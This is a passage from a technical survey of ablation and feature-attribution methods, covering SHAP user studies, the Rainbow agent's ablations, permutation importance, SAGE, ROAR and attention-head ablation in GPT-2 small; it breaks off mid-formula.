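More complicated questions take more runs. To check whether a model is sensitive to a feature, we can try random values within the range of interest and see whether the output ever changes. An output could change only in a very narrow part of the range, so a guarantee requires a limit on how steep the model can be. Let L be that limit, δ the size of the range and ε the smallest change in output that we care about. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs can give

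$$\text{specificity} = 1, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The fraction is the chance that a single run reveals the change in the worst case. If it is 20%, 20 runs will reveal the change about 99% of the time.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features we vary together. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that contain a watermark, in a model with a steepness limit of 1. To detect whether a 5% change in the pixels can change the output by more than 1%, with a sensitivity above 90%, they need about 20,000 runs. That is practical for many models, but the same method would need too many runs for a whole image. Researchers have developed faster searches, such as looking for masks that hide the parts of an image whose removal changes the output most, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out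 that nobody has established when these are reliable.

### Do SHAP values help people decide?

People also use SHAP values to help judge a case, which doesn't always require knowing what would happen if a feature changed. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested this use in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* with 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts. Many already knew about machine learning and Shapley values. The participants had to make decisions with a model's help, unlike those in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 studies.

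They reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets about maternal health, loans, home-equity credit, income and card fraud. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and usually a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, with short reasons in words. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers also recorded how long each decision took.

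The explanations came from eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they replaced missing features. Every participant saw different versions in random order, as well as some cases with no explanation. The statistical analysis allowed for differences in experience and in the difficulty of the cases.

The table gives the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, the baseline is having no explanation, so a ratio of 1 means the explanation made no difference. A ratio of 1.5 for accuracy would turn even odds of a correct decision into odds of 3 to 2. The baseline for clarity is the average across participants and explanations.

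| Replacement for missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random value from the whole range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from any record (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each value from a separate record | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar records (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
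| Values from an altered case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from records with particular outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy or made the typical decision faster, and replacing missing features with zero made it about 16% slower. But all eight estimates for confidence were above 1, and three versions raised confidence substantially. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a machine's output.

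The study is better evidence of increased confidence than of automation bias. To establish automation bias, we would want to know whether explanations made participants more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. The highest, 1.19, has a standard error of 0.23, so we can't rule out a modest benefit from that version. The study included only five professionals, so we can't conclude much about how experts differ from other users. The researchers also note that the experiments didn't capture how people might learn to use explanations over time.

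The researchers also checked whether common automated tests of explanations predict what people think of them. One such test removes features in the order of their SHAP values and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, so it evaluates SHAP by ablation. Explanations that did better on these tests weren't rated as clearer and didn't make participants more confident. Participants were less confident when an explanation concentrated the credit on fewer features, contrary to the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

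One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that SHAP values explain the model's score even when the score is wrong. If a fraud model wrongly gives an honest customer a high score, an analyst can catch the mistake only by noticing that one of the reasons given for the score makes no sense for this customer, which takes knowledge that the SHAP values don't contain.

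## The Rainbow game-playing agent: ablation by retraining

Many parts of a training recipe act only during training, so switching them off in a finished model changes nothing. Designers have to retrain the model without such a part to find out whether it is worth keeping.

In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six published improvements to an earlier program, Deep Q-Networks (DQN), into one agent that learned to play Atari video games. They then removed each improvement in turn, training a new agent every time.

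DQN is a neural network that takes the pixels on the screen and estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. It stores its last million moves and trains on random samples of them. For each sampled move, training pushes the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', a')$$

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the next state of the game, q is the network's estimate for an action in that state, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

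| Component | Change to DQN | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized replay | Trains more often on moves the network predicted badly | Large drop |
| Multi-step learning | Counts the rewards of the next three moves in the target, not just one | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | Predicts probabilities for 51 levels of total reward, not just the average | No difference for 40 million frames, then a growing gap |
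| Noisy networks | Explores by adding noise inside the network, not by choosing random actions | Worse overall, but slightly better in some games |
| Dueling network | Estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action | No significant difference overall |
| Double Q-learning | Chooses the next action with one copy of the network and values it with another | Little difference overall |

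Hessel and colleagues tested the agents on 57 games. They scaled each score so that 0% matched random play and 100% matched a human expert, and took the median over the games because a few very high scores would have dominated the mean. Rainbow's median was 223%, compared with 79% for DQN and 164% for the best earlier agent in the comparison. When games began from positions that human players had reached, Rainbow's median fell to 153%, which suggests that it played best from situations like those it had trained on.

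The full agent did better than the versions without prioritized replay or multi-step learning in 53 of the 57 games. Removing the dueling network seemed to hurt in games where the agent was already well above human level and to help in some where it was below. The median didn't show these differences because it is only the score in 29th place, which can stay the same while many other scores change.

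Hessel and colleagues write in their discussion that all but one of the components gave clear benefits. But in their own analysis, two components, the dueling network and double Q-learning, made little difference to the median.

### Why double Q-learning barely mattered

Double Q-learning corrects an upward bias in DQN's target. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. The larger estimate is then 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. DQN uses the larger estimate, so its target is too high on average. Double Q-learning uses one copy of the network to choose the action and another to value it, so an error that makes an action look attractive doesn't necessarily inflate its value too.

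Adding double Q-learning to DQN raised the median score from 79% to 117%, although the two figures come from different papers. But removing it from Rainbow changed little. To find out why, Hessel and colleagues compared the rewards the agents predicted with the rewards they then collected. The agents underestimated their rewards because Rainbow's distributional component can represent only total rewards between −10 and 10, and the real totals were often above 10. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this cap offsets the overestimation that double Q-learning was meant to correct.

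If this explanation is right, the small effect of removing double Q-learning is a case of redundancy, like the alarm that still sounds when one of its two sensors fails. The Rainbow paper predicts that double Q-learning would matter more if the agent could represent a wider range of returns, so widening that range and repeating the ablation would test the explanation.

The ablation also covers only one version of double Q-learning. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) presents another version that outperforms the standard combination of DQN and double Q-learning on the same 57 games. The new version also trained less often per step of play, but that difference alone doesn't explain the gain, because the standard version's performance hardly changed when the researchers trained it less often too.

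### Seven agents out of 64

Six components can be included or left out in 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Hessel and colleagues' ablation study tests seven of these, the full agent and the six versions with one component missing. Their comparison with earlier agents adds six more, DQN and five partial combinations, which leaves 51 untested.

Shapley values would require more of these agents. Adding the components to DQN one at a time until it becomes Rainbow, then repeating this in the reverse order, takes 12 agents in total. If the components interact only in pairs, these agents give exact Shapley values, apart from random variation in training.

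Even a few extra agents are expensive. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimate that training on one game takes about five days on a specialised processor, and that researchers usually need at least five runs to report confidence bounds. For 57 games, this comes to

$$57 \times 5 \times 5 \text{ days} = 1{,}425 \text{ days} = 34{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

They present this as the computing time needed to produce the evidence for Rainbow, but it covers only one agent. At the same rate, the seven agents in the ablation study would take about 27 years on one processor, and all 64 agents would take about 250 years. Hessel and colleagues report ten days per run, which would double these totals. Neither calculation includes the runs needed to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step.

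Obando-Ceron and Castro asked whether experiments that needed less computation would have led to the same conclusions. They used four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and five miniature Atari games. Training on the slowest control task took less than two hours on an ordinary processor, so they could train each agent 100 times. They trained each agent ten times on the miniature games. They measured each component both by adding it to DQN and by removing it from Rainbow.

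The full combination was again the best overall, but each component's value varied by task. Adding distributional learning alone sometimes made DQN worse, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped, as in the miniature version of Seaquest. Hessel and colleagues had found distributional learning useful on the full Atari games. A component's effect in an ablation study therefore depends on both the tasks and the other components.

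The loss function, which isn't one of the six components, also mattered. DQN is usually trained with the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squared error does. When Obando-Ceron and Castro trained DQN with squared error instead, it did much better on every small task, and sometimes better than the full Rainbow agent. An ablation study that removes only the new components wouldn't reveal that a choice inherited from the old system was hurting performance.

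Rainbow is no longer state of the art, but many of its components are still used. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) reported a median score close to Rainbow's using a twentieth of the data. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) describes an agent that trains on a desktop computer and keeps most of the six components. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts prioritized replay and multi-step learning among the most important, and says the value of the others depends more on the game, the implementation and the evaluation method.

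### Chance and retuning

Two training runs of the same agent can end with different scores, because each begins with different random weights and explores the game differently. Suppose an agent's score on one game has a standard deviation of 20 points from run to run. If we train two agents five times each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$20 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 13 \text{ points}$$

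A removal that really lowers the score by 10 points could then look harmless, or even helpful. We would need 32 runs of each agent to reduce the standard error to 5 points.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) examined results on the Atari 100k benchmark and found that single summary scores often led to different conclusions than a fuller statistical analysis did. The paper recommends reporting a range for each result and using the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and so depends on more of them than the median does.

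More runs don't make the comparison fair if the settings suit one agent better than the other. Suppose an agent scores 200 with a component and 150 without it, but the smaller agent would score 190 with a lower learning rate. Deleting the component alone lowers the score by 50 points, but the 10-point drop is more relevant to someone deciding whether to include the component, because they could retune the smaller agent. If researchers tune only the full agent, its components will tend to look more useful than they are.

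Hessel and colleagues used the same learning rate for every version of Rainbow and tuned only the most sensitive settings, by hand, because there were too many combinations to search. When they removed the noisy networks, they had to let the agent choose random actions instead, because it would otherwise have had no way to explore. Obando-Ceron and Castro tried several learning rates for each version, which was feasible because their tasks were small.

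### Removing a feature with and without retraining

We can also choose whether to retrain the model after removing a feature. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals both. A model that predicts y by averaging the two features makes no errors.

If we shuffle x₁ among the records and leave x₂ alone, the model averages an unrelated value x₁′ with the correct one. Its expected squared error is

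$$E\left[\left(\frac{x_1' + y}{2} - y\right)^2\right] = \frac{E[(x_1' - y)^2]}{4} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

If we instead train a new model without x₁, it can copy x₂, and its error is 0.

The first number is the permutation importance of x₁. Merrick, in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, traces the method back at least to Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests and defines it as the increase in average loss ℓ, which measures how bad a prediction is:

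$$E\bigl[\ell(f(X_1,\dots,Z_i,\dots,X_n),\,Y)\bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(f(X),\,Y)\bigr]$$

Zᵢ is a random value of feature i, drawn without regard to the other features, so the method can run the model on impossible inputs. For drop-and-retrain importance, we replace the first term with the loss of f₋ᵢ, a new model trained without feature i:

$$E\bigl[\ell(f_{-i}(X_{N \setminus \{i\}}),\,Y)\bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(f(X),\,Y)\bigr]$$

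Permutation importance and drop-and-retrain importance are both leave-one-out effects on performance. Permutation importance is the right measure for a hospital that wants to know how badly its current model would do if one field were scrambled. Drop-and-retrain importance is better for a hospital deciding whether to keep paying for a blood test, since it could train a new model without the test. In the example, we could drop either feature without losing performance, but not both.

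Merrick also shows how to calculate a confidence interval for permutation importance. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the limited data and the random replacements, but it treats the model as fixed. Drop-and-retrain importance has additional uncertainty from training two models.

### Sharing out predictive performance

A third measure, SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance), divides the model's performance among its features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define v(S) as the reduction in average loss when the model knows the features in S, compared with always predicting its average output:

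$$v(S) = E\bigl[\ell(f_\emptyset,\,Y)\bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),\,Y)\bigr]$$

Here f_S is the model's expected output given the features in S, and f_∅ is its average output. The SAGE values are the Shapley values of v. They explain how well the model predicts over a whole dataset, whereas SHAP explains a single prediction.

The definition uses conditional expectations, but the practical algorithm draws missing features from the marginal distribution. The table compares the measures for two models that both predict y perfectly. One averages the two features, and the other uses only x₁.

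| Measure | Averaging model: x₁, x₂ | Model that reads only x₁: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 |
| Drop-and-retrain | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| SAGE, marginal | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

A model that always predicted the mean would have an error of 1, so each pair of SAGE values adds up to 1. Permutation importance can exceed this total because a shuffled value is worse than no information. The second model's prediction always matches x₁′, which gives it an error of 2.

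Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by training models on several thousand subsets of features for each of five datasets. They then checked whether the summed importance values of a subset's features predicted how well its model performed. On images of handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.49 for SAGE and −0.45 for drop-and-retrain importance. Removing a single pixel has almost no effect on a retrained model, so the drop-and-retrain values were meaningless. Permutation importance also reached 0.49 and was slightly better than SAGE on a credit dataset. The test is therefore strong evidence against dropping pixels one at a time, but only weak evidence for choosing SAGE over permutation importance.

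SAGE can also reveal faults in data that a model is already using. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in records of a bank's marketing calls, the month's SAGE value fell sharply. A model retrained on the shifted months could have learned the new numbering, which would have hidden the fault.

### Deleting the most important pixels

Retraining can also help test explanation methods. A common test deletes the pixels that a method ranks as most important and measures how far a classifier's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of using images unlike those the classifier was trained on.

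They first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they had removed all 12 useless features.

For real images, they used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and three datasets, including ImageNet, which has over a million training images. They ranked the pixels of every image with each of 18 methods. They replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, in both the training and the test images, and trained five networks from scratch for each setting. For comparison, they also chose pixels to replace at random and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

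Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network, not from lost information.

| Ranking used to remove 90% of pixels | ImageNet accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
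| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 10.41% |

A good ranking should produce low accuracy. The first three methods, all based on the network's gradients, did worse than random removal, though they had appeared to work without retraining. The last two methods calculate the gradient for 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared results, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which doesn't square them, did badly. After Hooker and colleagues used it to remove 90% of the pixels from a dataset of food photographs, retrained networks still reached 83.14% accuracy, close to the 84.54% reached on intact images.

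### What retraining adds to the test

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the method was explaining. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative for the original network too. When accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may still have been informative, because the new network may have found the same information elsewhere. In the example where x₁ and x₂ both equal y, a method that correctly reports that the model reads only x₁ would fail ROAR, since removing x₁ and retraining leaves the error at 0. Hooker and colleagues remove pixels at several levels so that accuracy will drop once every copy of the information is gone.

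Images contain many such copies because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. When scattered pixels are removed, a retrained network can use their neighbours instead, but removing a whole region removes the neighbours too. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects. Smoothness, as well as accuracy, may therefore improve a ranking's ROAR score.

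*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tests this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Two methods had beaten the paper's own, possibly because their maps of importance were smoother. After smoothing, the paper's map did about as well as the other two. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related benchmark, ROAD.

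The CIFAR-10 experiment included DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. Accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels that DeepSHAP ranked highest were removed, so DeepSHAP did poorly at finding pixels that a classifier needs. But the original network may have relied on those pixels even though a new network could be trained to classify images without them, so the result doesn't show that DeepSHAP misdescribed the original network.

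The pattern of deleted pixels can also carry information. If a method removes exactly the pixels that make up a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the shape. Accuracy may then stay high even though the method found the right pixels.

The compute needed for retraining also limits the use of ROAR. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, for a total of 120 training runs. The paper uses CIFAR-10 because doing the same on ImageNet would have taken too much compute.

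### Can AI systems plan ablations?

Researchers now use language models to automate parts of their work, and have tested them on planning ablation studies. In *AbGen*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 1,500 test cases from 807 papers on language processing. They gave each model the background of a study and one part of its method, and asked for a detailed ablation design. Leading models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and o4-mini, produced much worse designs than human experts did. Automated graders also disagreed substantially with human graders about which designs were good.

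In a second benchmark, *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025), the models must also decide what to ablate. In one of its two tasks, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations, which the researchers compare with those in the full paper. In the other, the model reads a complete conference submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the researchers compare with the reviewers' requests.

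The current version of the benchmark includes models from 2026. The best of them, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations on average across the two tasks, and about a third of the ablations it proposed matched one. On the first task, ten doctoral students scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43 on a measure that combines these two proportions. The students covered only ten papers, and each chose one from a list of 15, so they may have picked subjects they knew.

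Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of the ablations GPT-5.4 proposed and found that 58 matched the papers and another seven were valuable even though they didn't match. Their automated judges agreed only moderately with human judges, although deciding whether two ablations match should be easier than judging the quality of a design, which AbGen's graders had to do.

The models were better at finding ablations that remove a component than ones that modify it, and 59% of the ablations in the papers were modifications. For modifications, the models often proposed changing a numerical setting instead of finding a meaningful substitute for the component. Removing a component can also require a substitute, as it did for Rainbow's noisy networks, and choosing one takes some knowledge of what the component does.

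## Attention heads in GPT-2 small: how to remove a component and test the result

Researchers disable a component of an existing model, without retraining it, to find out what the model relies on. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues introduced the simplest version of this method for attention heads in 2019. They set the output of one head at a time to zero in BERT, a language model with 144 heads, and found that most heads contributed little.

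*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited this experiment in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in total. The main task was copying. Each prompt contained four unrelated words, a full stop and the first three words again, as in "river table green stone. river table green", and the model had to predict the fourth word, "stone". Earlier research linked this kind of copying to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it.

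### Removing a head before the outputs mix

Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers for every position in the text. The model joins the 12 lists in a layer end to end and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by a matrix, the output projection. Let z₁ be the output of the first head and W₁ the 64 rows of the matrix that multiply it, and so on for the others. Apart from a constant, the result is

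$$z_1 W_1 + z_2 W_2 + \dots + z_{12} W_{12}$$

Each term is a list of 768 numbers, so every head can affect all 768 outputs. We remove a head by setting its z to zero before the multiplication, which deletes only that head's term.

The faulty method zeroes 64 of the 768 outputs after the multiplication. This deletes part of every head's contribution and leaves most of the target head's in place. Suppose a layer has two heads that output one number each, 3 and 1, and the projection returns their sum and difference, (4, 2). Removing the first head gives (1, −1), and removing the second gives (3, 3). Zeroing the first output after the projection gives (0, 2), which matches neither result.

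Huang found this mistake in existing code. On the copying task, the faulty method's effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap. The mistake is hard to spot from the results because the faulty method also produces a ranking of heads. A description that reads only "zeroed a head" is therefore incomplete, because readers need to know where the zeros went. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) specifies that the zeros go into the heads' slices of the input to the projection, at every position in the text.

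### Accuracy and log-probability

GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the copying sequences correctly. On a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, it got every answer wrong, so removing a component can't lower its accuracy there. On the copying task, accuracy falls only if the removal makes another word more probable than the right one. For example, if the removal lowers the probability of the right word from 60% to 35% and no other word gets above 20%, the model still predicts the right word and accuracy doesn't change.

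Huang therefore measured the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Its unit is the nat. The effect of a head is the average fall in log-probability when we remove it:

$$\Delta_h = \overline{\log p}_{\text{intact}} - \overline{\log p}_{\text{without } h}$$

In the example, the log-probability falls from −0.51 to −1.05, so the effect is 0.54 nats. The intact model's log-probability averaged −0.83 nats on copying (a probability of about 44%) and −7.44 nats on addition (about 1 in 1,700).

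Log-probability can reflect a change at either extreme, but equal changes don't always matter equally. Halving a probability lowers its log by 0.69 nats, whether it falls from 80% to 40% or from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 3,400. We learn little from the second change about GPT-2's ability to add, since it couldn't add to begin with.

### Held-out examples and matched controls

When we rank 144 heads, some of the top five may be there by luck. Huang guarded against this by choosing the heads on 100 copying sequences and measuring their effects on another 100. The ranking was almost the same on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Removing the five chosen heads one at a time had an average effect of 0.412 nats on the held-out sequences, so the probability of the right word typically fell by about a third.

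To judge whether 0.412 is large, we need to compare it with the effect of removing other heads. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. The second comparison matters because all later layers build on the output of an early head, so removing any early head may do unusual damage.

| Heads removed, one at a time | Average effect on copying (nats) | Range of the middle 90% of sets |
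|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the random sets matched the chosen heads, so the p-value was 0.001 in each comparison, the lowest that 1,000 draws can give. The comparisons reused the 144 effects Huang had already measured, so they needed no further runs of the model.

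This is strong evidence that the five heads matter more for copying than most heads do, but they might matter just as much for other tasks. To check, Huang removed the same heads during the addition task, which has nothing to do with copying. The average effect was about 0.273 nats, or two-thirds of the effect on copying, a difference of 0.139 nats. For about 8% of the random sets, the effect on copying exceeded the effect on addition by at least as much (p = 0.078). Huang then ran the experiment once more with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and the p-value rose to 0.274.

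In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats, with a p-value of 0.001, so the procedure can give a clear positive result. But addition is a poor control because these models can't add. A better test of whether the heads are specific to copying would use a second task that GPT-2 small does well.

Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which also suggests that they have a general role. An induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer, so the three in the first layer can't be induction heads, and Huang doesn't claim that any of the five are. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found that many tasks depend on certain heads in the first two layers of several larger models. Removing one such head from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63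 on programming and 38 on general tests.

After setting these universal heads aside, Bair and colleagues found specific ones. Removing the top five mathematics heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by 40.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by only 1.0 point on the general tests. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points.

Comparing the heads with random parts would not have been enough to separate the two kinds. Li and Subramani (2026) found a similar problem across six tasks and five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They selected a set of important components for each task and compared it with random sets of the same size and mix of component types. For most tasks, removing the selected set did more damage than removing a random one, but removing a set selected for another task did almost as much. A task's own set lowered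 its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than other tasks' sets did under one selection method, and by 5.4 points more under a second. The sets contained many MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, and different tasks mostly shared the same ones. This may be why the effects look less specific to each task than those found by Bair and colleagues, who removed only heads.

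### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Huang replaced the heads' outputs only with zeros, and noted that the effects could partly come from zeros being unlike the heads' normal outputs. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the words, with weights that add up to 1, so it is exactly zero only if those vectors cancel or are themselves zero. The later layers were trained alongside the head and may depend on its usual output even when that output is the same for every text.

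There are several alternative ways to remove an attention head. Let z(x) be the head's output for input x, f(x) the model's normal output, and f_a(x) the model's output when we replace z(x) with a. X and X′ are independent random inputs, and ℓ measures how much two outputs differ.

| Method | Replacement | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $a = 0$ | The head's average output and its variation between inputs |
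| Mean | $a = E[z(X')]$ | Only the variation |
| Resample | $a = z(X')$ | The information about x, which it replaces with information about another input |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a E[\ell(f_a(X), f(X))]$ | The variation, with the average moved to wherever it does least harm |

None of the four replacements depends on x, so they all remove what the head computed about this particular input, but they differ in what they keep. The mean over copying sequences keeps whatever the head outputs on every copying sequence. Suppose a head always produces the same vector when a text repeats itself, and later layers need that vector to copy. Replacing the head's output with this mean would put the vector back and show no effect. Zero ablation would remove the vector, and the mean over ordinary text would remove most of it.

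Li and Janson (2024) introduced the last method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion is the loss of the information the head carried about x. Spoofing is the effect of the replacement value, which can make the later layers treat x as a different input or give them a combination of values that no input would produce, like the pregnant man that SHAP can create.

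Suppose a head outputs a single number, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the later layers square it, so the model returns 1 or 9. The loss is the squared difference from the model's normal output.

| Method | Replacement | Model's output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| Optimal | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 5 | 16 |

Li and Janson prove that a replacement chosen without regard to the input can't have a lower loss than the best constant, whose loss here is 16. If we draw the replacement at random, its expected loss is an average of the losses of the constants we might draw, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. They conclude that any loss above the minimum comes from spoofing. Here that excess is 25 for zero, 1 for the mean and 16 for resampling. The minimum may also include some spoofing, because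 the best constant can be a value that the head never produces, like 2.24 here.

No formula gives the best constant for a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They measured the loss from ablating each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, on sentences that the model must complete with one of two names. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling. By their reasoning, about nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation comes from using zero as the replacement value.

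They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching sentence that has different names. Counterfactual ablation changes little except the information about the names, but closely matched sentences are hard to construct for most tasks. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. These results are good evidence for optimal ablation if we trust the counterfactual ranking.

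Optimal ablation can also understate a head's importance. Because we fit the constant to the task, the constant itself can improve the model's performance. For example, if the model answers "yes" to most of the test questions, the best constant may be one that makes "yes" more likely. The method measures how well the model could do without the head's information, which may be much better than it would do if the head stopped working.

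### Does the choice change the results?

Several recent papers repeated their experiments with a second replacement value. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did so for seven models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they ablated the 1% of units (the numbers each layer passes to the next) that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability. The drops in this rate under zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small.

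The near-perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kryvosheieva and colleagues seem to have used one mean for all the units in all the layers. In the five models, that mean was about 0.0001 or less, so the two methods replaced the units with almost the same number. In GPT-2 XL, the mean was often far from zero, and the results diverged. The choice between zeros and means also changed the comparison with random units. Averaged over the seven models, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points with zeros and 7.9 with means, but ablating random units lowered it by 1.7 points with zeros and 5.8 with means. The selected units therefore stand out from random ones much less when means are used.

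Bair and colleagues found that scores fell by similar amounts under zero and mean ablation of the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The drop on GSM8K was 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, and on a set of arithmetic questions it was 60.2 and 55.4. This is better evidence that those heads matter than zero ablation alone, since the result doesn't depend on replacing their outputs with zero. But they had found the heads by zero ablation, and a search with mean ablation might have picked different ones. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, also report similar results from the two methods in models with about a billion parameters, although they replaced weights rather than the outputs of heads.

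The results can diverge when researchers replace most of the network. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) selected about 52 of Llama-3.2-3B's 672 heads, which the model uses to classify the sentiment of texts in Indonesian and four related languages. In one test they ablated only these heads, and in another they ablated the other 620 or so. For comparison, they ran both tests with equally large sets of heads whose estimated relevance was close to zero. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the intact model's, averaged over the five languages.

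| Test | Replacement | Selected heads | Heads with near-zero relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when ablating the set | Mean | 29.9 | 5.8 |
| Accuracy lost when ablating the set | Zero | 16.0 | 5.6 |
| Accuracy kept when ablating all other heads | Mean | 90.9 | 62.1 |
| Accuracy kept when ablating all other heads | Zero | 64.0 | 69.9 |

When they ablated only the set, the selected heads mattered more with either replacement. When they kept only the set and replaced the other heads with zeros, the order reversed, and the supposedly irrelevant heads preserved more accuracy. Nur'aini and colleagues trusted the first test more because the second can reflect redundancy or the removal of heads that were interfering. Another reason to expect the reversal is that they had pruned the selected set partly by how well it did when they replaced the other heads with their means, which gave it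 an advantage in the third row but not in the fourth.

These results suggest that the choice of replacement value matters least when we remove a few heads with large effects, and more when the effects are small, the average outputs are far from zero, or most of the network is removed. Trying a second value takes only one more run per ablation, so there is little reason to rely on one when the conclusion concerns only a handful of heads.

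### Estimating many ablations from one gradient

Testing every head separately takes one forward pass per head, meaning one run of the model from input to output, plus one for the intact model. With L layers of H heads each, that is

$$L \times H + 1$$

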